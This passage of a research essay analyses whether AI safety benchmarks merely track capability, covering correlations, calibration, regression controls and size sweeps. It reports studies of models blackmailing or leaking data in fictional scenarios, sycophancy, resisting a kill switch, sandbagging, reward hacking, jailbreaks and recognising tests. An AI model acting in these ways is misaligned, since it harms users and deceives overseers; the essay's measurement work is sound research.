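| TAP | Resisting attacks that another model refines | −42.8% | −22.5% |
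| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lack of hazardous biological knowledge | −87.5% | −91.1% |

The benchmarks most correlated with capability mostly reward a correct or competent answer. Some were once less closely tied to ability. ANLI, for instance, consists of questions that fooled the best models of their day, but for the models in this sample it behaves like an ordinary reasoning test. AdvGLUE adds typos and paraphrases to GLUE, a standard set of language tests. Its correlation with capability is 65.5%, against 61.7% for GLUE, so the changes did not separate robustness from ability.

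ETHICS tests whether a model recognises what is right, while the sycophancy and MACHIAVELLI benchmarks measure what it tends to do. Ren and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain why the benchmarks' correlations with capability have opposite signs. They warn against relying on the distinction without measuring the correlations, since plausible verbal arguments had predicted them poorly.

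WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone make weapons, and its safety score falls as accuracy rises. The correlation of −87.5% therefore means that more capable models know more hazardous biology, as expected. WMDP is a capability test with its sign reversed, and it measures little about how models behave.

The paper concludes that around half of the benchmarks track capability. Its main results cover twenty language benchmarks if WMDP's three parts count as one, and ten of them have a correlation with capability above 40%. Another four (TAP, MACHIAVELLI, sycophancy and WMDP) are below −40%. More capable models tend to do worse on these four, so they don't belong in a count of benchmarks open to safetywashing. But a researcher asking whether a behaviour changes with capability should include them, which brings the count to fourteen of twenty.

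Chat training greatly changes some of these correlations. Ren and colleagues write that the analysis doesn't change markedly for base models, and for sycophancy that's right (−65.6%). But for human-written jailbreaks, the correlation is −79.2% among base models and −31.4% among chat models. From base to chat models, the correlation changes from −31.6% to 28.5% for CrowS-Pairs and from 30.8% to −37.3% for the ambiguous BBQ questions. A plausible explanation for the jailbreak result is that base models aren't trained to refuse, so a more capable one probably writes more usable harmful text. Chat training adds refusals, and developers differ in how much effort they put into them, which would weaken the correlation with capability.

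### Where compute and capability disagree

For ETHICS, sycophancy and the other benchmarks with strong correlations, the correlations with capability and with compute differ by less than 5 percentage points, so it hardly matters which measure is on the horizontal axis. The difference is more than 15 points for CrowS-Pairs, BBQ, MACHIAVELLI and the three kinds of jailbreak, and in all six cases the correlation with compute is closer to zero.

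Some of this follows from arithmetic. Compute and capability rank the models in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 96.5% among base models. Two rankings that are so alike can't have very different correlations with a third. If *r* is a benchmark's correlation with capability and ρ the correlation between capability and compute, the benchmark's correlation with compute must lie within

r·ρ ± √((1 − r²)(1 − ρ²))

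Compute and capability correlate at ρ = 0.965, so a benchmark with an 82.2% capability correlation, like ETHICS, must have a compute correlation between 64% and 94%. The two axes can differ more when the capability correlation is weak. For CrowS-Pairs, at 28.5%, the compute correlation can be anywhere from 2% to 53%, and the observed 2.8% is close to the bottom of that range. The range is probably wider among chat models, because chat training disturbs the order of capability by size. In the base versions of Qwen1.5, capability rises with every step up in size, but in the chat versions, the 72-billion-parameter model scores slightly below the 32-billion one (0.76 against 0.93).

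The samples also differ, since five chat models lack a compute figure. Both samples are small enough for chance to matter. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly −41% to 46% for CrowS-Pairs' correlation with compute, and −12% to 61% for its correlation with capability. The two correlations use mostly the same models, so part of the error cancels when we compare them, but a proper test would recompute both on the same 21 models.

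Errors in the compute estimates are a less likely cause, because they would shrink all the compute correlations by about the same proportion, and those for ETHICS and sycophancy didn't shrink. The remaining explanations are the five missing models, chance, or a real difference between ability that comes from compute and ability that comes from better data or post-training. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

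By the 40% cutoff, MACHIAVELLI and TAP have a low correlation with compute, but their correlation with capability is not low. A researcher who plots them against compute might therefore conclude that scale makes little difference, while one who plots them against capability would conclude that more capable models behave worse.

### The Brier score

The choice of metric on the vertical axis can matter as much as the choice of horizontal axis, and the clearest case in the paper is calibration. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 70% of the questions where it is 70% sure. A common way to measure this is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probabilities a model gives and what turns out to be true. Lower is better. If *c* is the model's confidence and *p* the share of answers at that confidence that are correct, the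 score splits into two parts:

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

The left-hand part is the calibration error. The right-hand part, called refinement, doesn't depend on whether the stated confidence is accurate. For a model that is right more than half the time, refinement shrinks as the model answers more questions correctly.

Three invented models show the consequence:

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Calibration error | Refinement | Brier score |
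|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| B | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| C | 90% | 99% | 0.008 | 0.09 | 0.098 |

Models A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but B has a much better Brier score. Model C is overconfident but still scores much better than A because it is more accurate.

Real models show the same effect. Across chat models tested on MMLU, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. Root mean square (RMS) calibration error, the square root of the Brier score's calibration term, had a correlation of 20.1%. For image classifiers tested on ImageNet, the correlations were 98.5% and 15.2%. A researcher who plotted Brier scores against capability would conclude that calibration improves steadily, although the trend would mostly reflect accuracy.

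RMS calibration error isn't entirely independent of accuracy either. Among chat models, its correlation with capability was 38.6% on the medical test MedQA and 47.9% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. The PIQA figure is above the paper's cutoff, but it dropped to −7.0% after the researchers rescaled each model's confidence with a single fitted number.

The Brier score works well enough for comparing two calibration methods on one model, because accuracy stays about the same. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will limit themselves to such uses. BBQ has a second set of questions whose context supplies the answer, which its creators present as a check on question-answering. Scores on this set have a capability correlation of 76.8%, but Google DeepMind still reported them as a safety result.

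### What high and low correlations mean

A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. If TruthfulQA does measure truthfulness, its 81.2% correlation is good news, since more capable models will repeat fewer falsehoods without special effort. Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should focus on problems that scaling won't fix. They also caution that a benchmark might correlate with capability only because it fails to capture the cases where greater capability doesn't bring greater safety.

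A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good either, as the paper points out. A benchmark that returned random numbers would have a correlation of about zero with everything. Noise multiplies a correlation by the square root of the test's reliability, which is the share of its variance that isn't noise. A safety property with a true correlation of 80% with capability would show only 40% on a benchmark with a reliability of 0.25. The five parts of ETHICS have correlations between 38.8% and 75.0%, while the combined score reaches 82.2%. Averaging out noise may well be part of the reason.

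A benchmark can also have a low correlation with capability because nearly every model gets the same score. Many benchmarks also have weaknesses unrelated to capability. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% test only risks that their designers had defined in advance, 79% mainly report pass or fail rates, and 68% use isolated single-turn exchanges. A benchmark with all three limitations could have no correlation with capability, so its trend would be free of the capability confound but still a poor guide to whether larger models do more harm.

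### Objections to the method

In the LessWrong discussion, the reader shash42 objected that the correlations describe the history of AI development more than the benchmarks. Newer models are more capable, and their developers could also draw on more safety research, so a positive correlation might come from either. If developers started removing hazardous knowledge from their best models, the WMDP correlation could turn positive even though the benchmark hadn't changed. Someone could also deliberately lower the correlation by adding more safety-trained models to the sample.

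This seems right to me as far as it goes, and more recent data make it harder to dismiss.

*One Capability or Many?* (2026) covers newer academic and economic benchmarks and reports that the first component accounts for 79.4% of the variance between models, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks. Scores on all the benchmarks rise steeply with release date, so anything else that has changed steadily over the same years, such as the amount of safety training, will also correlate with capability.

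The co-author adamk accepted most of the objection, replying that the correlations depend on which models and capability benchmarks are included. The paper doesn't claim that they will hold for more capable models or new safety techniques, adamk said, but they are a practical starting point for asking which safety problems will persist with scale. In adamk's view, the method makes most sense within one class of models trained with the same mix of techniques, or even within one model family.

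Eight of the paper's 26 chat models belong to the Qwen1.5 family. They range from 0.5 to 110 billion parameters and include three of the five models with the lowest capability scores. The other 18 come from seven developers with different training recipes. A correlation across all 26 models combines the effect of size within families with differences between developers, so it estimates neither the total nor the direct effect of size.

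Another commenter, nostalgebraist, asked about the paper's use of "slope", which Ren and colleagues mention as a second sign that a benchmark is open to safetywashing. In an ordinary linear regression,

slope = correlation × (spread of the benchmark scores ÷ spread of the capability scores)

so once we know the correlation, the slope adds only how much the benchmark scores vary between models. nostalgebraist suggested reporting that variation directly, and adamk agreed that it was the more natural description. For scaling trends the point is useful because a strong correlation can go with a nearly flat line. MACHIAVELLI scores, for example, hardly changed from model to model, so even a reliable correlation of −49.9% would amount to a small change in conduct.

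### A general alignment factor in newer models

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) applies the same kind of analysis to safety. Petrova and Burden, who work at Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, tested 24 models from nine developers, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Their 904 scenarios cover 37 behaviours and put the model under some pressure to misbehave. In one, a user wants help polishing a pitch for a business that loses $90 on every customer, and cites past fundraising and a well-known start-up programme when the model objects. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the responses from 1 to 5. On a sample of 50 scenarios, its grades correlated at 0.84 with those of human raters.

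Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on the others. The first principal component of the 37 behaviours explained 60.2% of the variance, and the second explained 7.8%. Petrova and Burden call the first component a general alignment factor, by analogy with the general factor in human intelligence tests. To check whether it only measured capability, they compared it with the Epoch Capabilities Index across 19 models. The correlation was 0.72, so capability accounts for about 52% of the factor's variance.

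With 19 models, that share is very uncertain. The same approximation as before gives an interval of about 0.40 to 0.88 for the correlation, or 16% to 78% of the variance. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that they estimated the factor from fewer models than behaviours, and that the behaviours may move together because developers apply similar training to all of them rather than because of one underlying trait.

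A confounder could explain part of the correlation, since the developers with the most capable models may also do the most safety training. Closed models averaged 4.05 and open ones 3.41. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS 120B came seventh, while Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 405B came eighteenth. This suggests that the developer's training methods matter a lot and that parameter count alone would predict these scores poorly.

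The correlation between capability and resistance to sycophancy seems to have gone from negative to positive since the models of 2023 and 2024. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of −66.8%. In the newer study, resistance to sycophancy has a correlation of 0.885 with the general factor. The bound used above for compute then implies a correlation with capability of at least about 0.3, assuming the 19 models with an Epoch score resemble the full 24. The tests are different, so the comparison is loose, but adamk and colleagues had predicted a similar change. They noted that TruthfulQA had been less correlated with scale among weaker models, and expected sycophancy to follow the same pattern.

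Robustness to attacks was the lowest-scoring category for 14 of the 24 models, including the top three. Resistance to prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's answer, had a correlation of only 0.49 with the general factor. This fits the weak results for jailbreaks in the older sample. A few other behaviours also correlated only weakly with the factor, but for some of these, such as deliberate underperformance on tests, scores were so close to the maximum that there was little variation to correlate.

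Self-preservation was the only behaviour with a negative correlation (−0.113). Petrova and Burden's rubric gives a model a 5 for supporting a kill switch and a 1 for asking to have it removed, so the negative correlation means that models with better conduct overall did slightly worse on self-preservation. Petrova and Burden interpret it the opposite way, as evidence that well-aligned models show less self-preservation. With a correlation this weak across 24 models, the safest reading is that there's no clear relationship.

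### Separate indexes for capability and risk

The Center for AI Safety, the research group behind *Safetywashing*, no longer relies on one ranking. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a dashboard with separate indexes for capability and risk. The six risk tests include MACHIAVELLI, measures of jailbreak resistance and of overconfidence on hard questions, and MASK, which checks whether pressure makes a model lie and was designed to measure honesty separately from accuracy. Several of these resemble the benchmarks that had low correlations with capability in the 2024 paper. When the dashboard launched, Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on capability and ninth on risk, while Claude Opus 4.5 averaged second on capability and was the safest. Risk scores therefore varied widely even among models of similar capability.

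Results for AI agents, which take actions with tools, are even less settled. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found that benchmarks rank models in contradictory orders. Several of the benchmarks it reviews give early evidence that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own.

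## Regressions that control for capability

Compute and capability rank models in nearly the same order, so correlating a safety score with each one separately can't show which it follows. Researchers usually use regression to predict the safety score from capability, subtract the prediction, and check whether model size explains any of what is left.

### Residualising and partial correlation

To residualise a misalignment measure on capability, a researcher fits a straight line through all the models,

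predicted measure = i + b × capability

and subtracts each model's predicted value from its actual one. The difference is the residual, which shows how much more or less a model misbehaves than models of its ability usually do. Residuals have zero linear correlation with capability, because the line has already taken that part out.

To test whether size is associated with the safety measure at fixed capability, the researcher also regresses size on capability and correlates the two sets of residuals. The result is the partial correlation between size and the measure, controlling for capability. The table shows the calculation for four invented models, with size as the base-10 logarithm of parameters in billions.

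| Model | Log size | Capability | Misbehaviour rate | Residual rate | Residual log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1.5 | 20% | −3 | −0.7 |
| B | 2 | −0.5 | 40% | +9 | +1.1 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 30% | −9 | −0.1 |
| D | 1 | 1.5 | 50% | +3 | −0.3 |

The fitted lines are 35 + 8 × capability for the misbehavior rate and 1 + 0.2 × capability for log size. Model B is large but not very capable, and it misbehaves 9 points more often than its capability predicts. The two sets of residuals correlate at 0.67, while the raw rate and log size correlate at 0.63. Controlling for capability changes the correlation little because size and capability are only loosely related in this sample.

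The same number follows from the three ordinary correlations, without any regression. Writing s for size, m for the measure and c for capability:

r(s, m given c) = [r(s, m) − r(s, c) × r(m, c)] / √[(1 − r(s, c)²) × (1 − r(m, c)²)]

The numerator is the correlation between size and the measure, minus the correlation they would have if capability were their only link. The denominator rescales this difference to lie between −1 and 1. For the four models, the formula gives (0.632 − 0.316 × 0.800) / √(0.900 × 0.360), which is 0.67 again.

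The formula also works on ranks, so it can be applied to Spearman correlations. *Safety, or Just Capability?* uses a variant that regresses the ranks on capability rank, then ranks the residuals again before correlating them. On 18 models, the standard method and the variant gave +0.49 and +0.41 for one adjusted correlation, and +0.41 and +0.47 for another. Two reasonable methods can differ by this much, so the second decimal place isn't very meaningful.

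### When compute and capability are almost the same variable

Ren and colleagues found that resistance to sycophancy had a correlation of −0.668 with capability and also −0.668 with compute. They didn't publish the correlation between compute and capability for the same chat models, but for base models it was 0.965. Borrowing that figure for illustration, the partial correlation between sycophancy resistance and compute, controlling for capability, is

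(−0.668 + 0.668 × 0.965) / √[(1 − 0.668²) × (1 − 0.965²)] ≈ −0.12

Because the two correlations with sycophancy are equal, the partial correlation with capability, controlling for compute, is also −0.12. Compute and capability together explain about 45% of the variance in the sycophancy ranks, and either one alone explains almost as much, so the small partial correlations don't show that either variable hardly matters. The trend is strong, but the data give almost no information about which variable accounts for it.

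Statisticians call this problem collinearity. They measure its cost with the variance inflation factor, which for two explanatory variables with correlation ρ is

1 / (1 − ρ²)

Because compute and capability have a correlation of 0.965, the variance of each estimated coefficient is about 14.5 times as large as it would be if they were unrelated, and the standard error is about 3.8 times as large. A regression of the sycophancy ranks on both variables gives each a standardised coefficient of −0.34. With the 21 chat models that have compute figures, the 95% interval for either coefficient runs from roughly −1.7 to +1.1. It would take around 275 models with the same correlation to match the precision of a regression on one variable.

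Small changes in the data can also reverse the conclusion. If the correlations had been −0.70 with capability and −0.65 with compute, the partial correlations would be −0.37 for capability and +0.14 for compute. A researcher might then report that capability makes models more sycophantic while compute makes them less so, based on differences far smaller than the sampling error.

The correlation between compute and capability is probably lower among chat models. If it were 0.90, the variance inflation factor would be 5.3 and the partial correlation −0.21. Collinearity would then be less severe, but 21 models would still be too few to separate the effects of compute and capability.

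Collinearity is a much smaller problem for forecasting than for estimating what would happen if only compute or only capability changed. If the two keep their usual relationship in the next model, a regression on either one predicts that model's sycophancy about equally well.

### An audit of 40 models

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (July 2026) is the most detailed recent attempt to adjust safety scores for capability. Its capability score is the average of standardised results on MMLU and GPQA, which the auditors measured themselves using the same questions and settings for every model. Its misalignment measure comes from 100 decisions in fictional scenarios where a model can blackmail someone or leak confidential information. Mistral-Large did one or the other in 85% of its decisions, and OpenAI's o3-mini in 1%. A higher score means that a model avoided these actions more often, so a negative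 correlation with capability means that more capable models behave worse.

On the first 21 models, the correlation between capability and misalignment safety was −0.45, meaning that more capable models tended to score lower on safety. The auditors then added 19 more models, among which the correlation was +0.07, and the correlation for all 40 weakened to −0.16. The 95% intervals are wide, at about −0.85 to +0.09 for the original models and −0.54 to +0.22 for the full set. Both include zero, as does the interval for the change in correlation, so the data don't establish that newer models follow a different trend.

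The auditors checked whether a different mix of developers explained the drop. They drew sets of 21 models from the larger pool, matching the number from each developer in the original set, and the median correlation was −0.17. So the mix of developers alone doesn't account for the original −0.45. Chance or a real change between generations could still explain the drop.

Across the same 20 models, the capability score had a correlation of −0.41 with misalignment safety and +0.60 with success on simulated retail tasks, where a model works through a conversation with a customer. The retail correlation shows that the score reflects some practical competence, even though it comes from two tests of static knowledge.

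The auditors also calculated the correlation separately for each developer with at least four models. This keeps some of the training recipe constant, since models from one developer share more of it than models from different developers.

| Developer | Capability and misalignment safety | Capability and jailbreak safety | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +0.71 | +0.67 | 5 |
| OpenAI | +0.59 | +0.64 | 8 |
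| Meta | −0.40 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Google | −0.60 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | −0.90 | +0.80 | 5 |
| Mistral | −1.00 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Weighted average | −0.14 | +0.26 | |

The averages are near zero because the figures are positive for some developers and negative for others, and few are close to the average. At Anthropic and OpenAI the more capable models tended to be safer, while at Mistral each more capable model was less safe. However, four models have only 24 possible orders, so a perfect reversal has a 1 in 24 chance of occurring by accident. The table is decent evidence that no single slope fits every developer, but weak evidence about any one company.

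No single company accounts for the differences between developers that remained after the adjustment for capability. The effect size for misalignment stayed between 0.27 and 0.39 whichever developer the auditors left out. Among three models with about the same capability score, o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaking in 99% of decisions, xAI's Grok-4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%.

Adjusting for capability can also reveal agreement between two safety tests. AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful multi-step task an agent carries out, had an adjusted correlation of +0.72 with a jailbreak test across 19 models. Resampling whole developers gives an interval of +0.17 to +0.97. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the auditors interpret the correlation as agreement between two tests of the same behaviour and warn against reading it as a sign of general safety.

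### A weak common factor after residualising

Residualising can also test whether different alignment evaluations measure something in common besides ability. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, on 33 evaluations of behaviours such as deception, sycophancy and reward hacking (getting credit for a task by exploiting flaws in how it is scored). Some of these evaluations could partly measure ability, since a model that knows more will make fewer false claims.

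Their capability score is the average of standardised results on GPQA, the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (a contest for high-school students) and SWE-bench Verified. They regressed each evaluation on this score, kept the residuals and correlated the evaluations with one another again:

| Statistic | Before | After | Range expected by chance, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between evaluations | 0.107 | 0.063 | −0.020 to 0.029 |
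| Variance explained by the first principal component | 28.2% | 28.8% | 15.3% to 20.8% |
| Correlation when predicting a left-out evaluation | 0.288 | 0.165 | −0.097 to 0.101 |

For the last row, the researchers computed the first component from 32 evaluations and used it to rank the models on the one they left out. All three statistics stay above the range that random shuffling produces, so some common factor remains after the adjustment, but it's weak. With an average correlation of 0.063, a model's result on one evaluation is usually of little use for predicting its result on another.

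The first component's share looks unaffected by the adjustment partly because the adjustment leaves fewer components. Thirteen models can vary in 12 independent directions, and residualising on one variable leaves 11, so the average share per component rises from 8.3% to 9.1% even if nothing else changes. The average correlation fell by about two fifths, which is a better guide to how much capability contributed.

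All 13 models come from one company, so their training recipes are presumably more similar than those in a mixed sample. Petrova and Burden's general alignment factor explained 60.2% of the variance across nine developers, and some of the gap may come from differences between developers, which are absent from a single-company sample. The evaluations also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

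### Giving each family its own starting point

Instead of adjusting for capability, a researcher can adjust for model family. Potter, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VMDT*, tested 19 models that answer questions about videos and fitted the equation

y = constant + a₀ × log₁₀(size) + a₁ × GPT + a₂ × InternVL + … + a₆ × VideoLLaMA

y is the score on one measure, and each family name stands for a variable that is 1 for models in that family and 0 for the rest. Claude is the baseline, so its models have 0 for every family variable. These variables give each family its own intercept, while all the families share the slope a₀. Subtracting each family's average from its models' scores and log sizes, then fitting one line to all the models, gives the same slope.

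The results can differ a lot from those of a plain correlation. The last column of the table shows the change in the measure for a tenfold increase in parameters, and "significant" means significant at the 5% level.

| Measure | Correlation with log size, all models | Slope with family indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring a location from a driving video (a privacy risk) | 0.543, significant | +7.5 points, not significant |
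| Associating age with social status | 0.645, significant | +0.049, significant |
| Age bias in decisions such as hiring | 0.297, not significant | +0.046, significant |
| Historically inaccurate answers that favour diversity | −0.441, not significant | −0.095, significant |

Adding family indicators to a regression can remove a trend or reveal one. For location inference, the pooled trend arose partly because the larger models belonged to families that were better at the task. For age bias in decisions, differences between families hid a trend within them. The lack of statistical significance for location inference doesn't show that size has no effect, because a slope of 7.5 points is fairly large and the regression estimated eight coefficients from only 19 models.

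The shared slope also depends heavily on one family, InternVL2.5. Its seven models range from about 1 to 78 billion parameters and account for about 58% of the variation in log size within families. Claude has only one model, which its family intercept fits exactly, so it has no influence on the slope.

Five of the 19 models are closed, and Potter and colleagues had to guess their sizes. They repeated the analysis under four sets of guesses, with GPT-4o between 400 billion and a trillion parameters, and the trends persisted. On a logarithmic axis, a 50% error in a guess moves a model only slightly.

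Family indicators control for whatever the models in a family share, such as architecture and much of the training data, but they don't separate size from capability. The VMDT equation has no capability term, so a₀ estimates the total effect of size within a family, including any effect that passes through capability. This matters a great deal for location inference, because working out a city from a street scene is itself a capability. A researcher could add a capability score to the equation, but size and capability rise together within families, so collinearity would return.

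### Treating capability as a hidden variable

A regression on MMLU treats the MMLU score as if it were capability. The structured capabilities model in Kearns's thesis treats capability as a hidden variable instead, which size influences and benchmarks measure with error:

capability = w × log(parameters) + error

benchmark score = loading × capability + error

The loading is how strongly a benchmark's score depends on a capability. Kearns allowed for five capabilities, each with its own w, and estimated everything together from the open models' scores on the 19 reasoning tasks described earlier.

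Before fitting the model, Kearns residualised in the opposite direction, removing the effect of parameter count from the task scores. The average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Parameter count therefore explains some of why models that do well on one task also do well on others, but much of the correlation remains.

In the ordinary factor analysis, the dominant factor explained 72% of the variance that the tasks share, while the three largest factors in the structured model explain 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns presents the removal of the dominant factor as an advantage of the new model, but the size term probably isn't responsible, because a version without that term, fitted to scores transformed to undo saturation, gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). Parameter count also still explains between 38% and 55% of the variance in the structured model's three large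 factors.

A prediction test is more informative for choosing an axis. Kearns left out one task at a time, estimated capabilities from the other 18, and used them to predict how the top fifth of models would score on the missing task. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for a principal-component method and 3.56 for parameter count alone. One task, on sequences of events in time, inflates all three averages, but without it the error for parameter count is still more than twice that of either alternative. The difference between the structured model and the principal-component method wasn't statistically significant.

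So capability estimates from other benchmarks are clearly better than parameter count at predicting further abilities. The thesis does not measure misbehaviour, and the result may not carry over to it. A researcher could extend the model by adding a misalignment measure with arrows from both size and capability. That would reduce the problem of noisy benchmarks, but hidden causes such as safety training could still bias the estimates of both effects.

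### What regression can't repair

Correlations across only a few models are unreliable. The audit of agent-safety benchmarks first found a strong trade-off between two safety tests across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64. At 18 models the correlation was +0.02. Among random sets of seven drawn from the 18, a quarter gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The audit calculated that even with 18 models, a correlation would need to be about 0.62 for the analysis to detect it 80% of the time. Adding control variables makes this worse, since each one uses up information, and collinear ones use up more.

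**Noisy or incomplete capability scores.** Suppose that size affects a behaviour only through capability, and that true capability has a correlation of 0.9 with size and 0.8 with the behaviour. The partial correlation between size and behaviour, controlling for true capability, is then zero. If researchers control instead for a capability score with a reliability of 0.8, meaning that a fifth of its variance is noise, the partial correlation is 0.35. They would wrongly conclude that size has an effect independent of capability.

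More questions can reduce this kind of noise, and the audit's scores were already fairly precise. On MMLU, the typical standard error was 1.6 points, while the standard deviation across models was 8.7. But more questions of the same kind wouldn't make MMLU or GPQA measure abilities they don't cover, such as planning or tool use.

A regression that leaves out the training recipe can mislead, as a reinforcement-learning experiment by Jagadeesh and colleagues shows. They trained two copies of the same model with the same amount of compute, but for one copy they replaced 5% of the training data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. That copy did better on 44 of 53 alignment evaluations and also scored higher on GPQA (76.2% against 71.5%) and on the coding test SWE-Bench Pro (30.5% against 23.4%).

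In a regression across many models, these two copies would look like evidence that capability improves conduct, although the change in training caused both gains. Indicators for model family wouldn't help, because both copies belong to the same family, and controlling for size or compute wouldn't help either. The researcher would need to know what was in the training data, which outsiders almost never do.

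Controlling for capability also removes the part of size's effect on safety that passes through capability. More data wouldn't change that, so it's worth reporting the unadjusted trend next to the adjusted one.

Controlling for capability can also remove part of what a test is meant to measure. For example, giving accurate answers depends partly on knowing facts, so residualising a factuality test on capability removes some of the factuality from the score.

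## Size sweeps within one model family

A size sweep repeats one measurement on several sizes of one model family. The same developer made all the models, usually from similar data and with similar post-training, so differences between developers can't produce the trend. This helps when developers keep their training data secret, because a regression can adjust for a model's family but not for undisclosed data.

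Larger models in a family are also more capable, took more compute to train and usually have more and wider layers. A sweep therefore estimates the total effect of size, including any effects of these other differences.

### What a family holds constant

Some model families suit size sweeps much better than others, and Pythia was designed for them. Its 16 main models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the same text in the same order, so a fitted exponent is the same whether the axis is parameter count or pretraining compute.

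Qwen2.5 covers a more useful range, with seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. But its sizes differ in depth, width and pretraining settings, so a trend across them could partly reflect those settings. Canale, who used both families, describes the Qwen2.5 results as trends between checkpoints of one family, not as effects of size alone.

Canale also proposes a protocol for such studies, with at least five sizes that span a factor of 100 and the same data and recipe throughout. The studies start from base checkpoints so that the researcher can apply one alignment procedure to every size. The protocol excludes models too weak for the task, since a base model with 70 million parameters can't be sycophantic in any meaningful sense. It also uses two kinds of attacker, one fixed and one that grows with the model, because a fixed attacker may find a shrinking share of failures as models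 get stronger, which would make the trend look better than it is.

The number of sizes matters a great deal for precision. For *m* sizes spaced evenly on a logarithmic axis, the 95% interval around a fitted exponent extends on each side by

t × σ / √S, where S = (R × ln 10)² × m(m + 1) / (12(m − 1))

*R* is the number of tenfold steps between the smallest and largest model, σ is the typical scatter of the measure's natural logarithm around the line, and *t* is the value from Student's distribution with m − 2 degrees of freedom. Five sizes over a factor of 100 give an uncertainty of 0.87σ in the exponent, and seven sizes give 0.63σ. Three sizes over a factor of 13.5, the range of Google's Gemma 2 family, give about 6.9σ, mostly because *t* rises from 3.2 to 12.7. If points typically miss the line by 30%, the exponent is uncertain by about 0.26 with the five sizes and about 2 with the three.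 Two sizes always lie exactly on a line, so they give no estimate of the scatter. Most of the published comparisons Canale reviewed have two to five sizes.

### Evaluation awareness: a power law that depends on the families

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, worries safety researchers because a model that recognises a test could behave better during it than afterwards. Two recent studies measured it with nearly the same method and reached opposite conclusions about how it changes with scale.

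Both used linear probes to look for information in a model's internal activations. The researchers ran 203 pairs of contrasting prompts through each model, with one prompt in each pair labelled as evaluation and the other as deployment. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation for one label from the average for the other to get a direction in the model's activation space. They then scored 400 new prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half from tests and half from deployment, by how far their activations lay along that direction.

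The result is an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen prompt of one kind scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt of the other. A value of 0.5 means the probe can't tell the two kinds apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. Both studies report the layer with the best result.

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, report results for 15 models from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They plotted the distance of each model's best AUROC from 0.5 against parameter count and found an upward curve, which they describe as a power law that allows forecasts for larger models. They don't state its exponent, which makes a forecast hard to check. The distance can't exceed 0.5, so a rising power law can't hold indefinitely.

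There is little evidence within families. Outside Qwen, the paper names only ten models: five sizes of Gemma-3, two each of Phi-3 and Llama 3.1, and GPT-OSS-20B. The total of 15 models may include Qwen models that Chaudhary and colleagues left out of the main analysis. Only Gemma-3 has enough sizes to show the shape of a scaling curve.

They excluded Qwen because of its unusual pattern across layers, which they linked to earlier reports that Qwen models had seen some benchmarks during training. According to their appendix, the Qwen models also don't show the expected increase with size. Leaving out a family that doesn't fit will make the remaining trend look more regular, whatever the reason. Prompt format can also move a point on the plot without any change in the model. GPT-OSS-20B's peak AUROC was substantially higher with its default chat template than with two alternatives.

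Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, sampled more sizes per family and still included Qwen. The table gives each model's best AUROC and the depth of the layer where it occurred, from 0 (start of the network) to 1 (end). The last column gives the model's accuracy when Manek asked it directly whether each prompt came from a test or from deployment (guessing would give 50%).

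| Model | Best AUROC | Depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61.0% |
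| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 51.5% |

In Qwen 2.5, the AUROC rises, drops at 7 billion parameters and partly recovers. Its rank correlation with size across the six models is −0.09, so there is essentially no trend. In Gemma 2, the AUROC falls with each increase in size. The highest value in the table is from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters.

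The table also shows how easily a sparse sample can mislead. Testing only the 0.5B and 3B Qwen models would show a clear rise with size, testing only 3B and 7B would show a clear fall, and testing only 0.5B and 32B would show almost no change.

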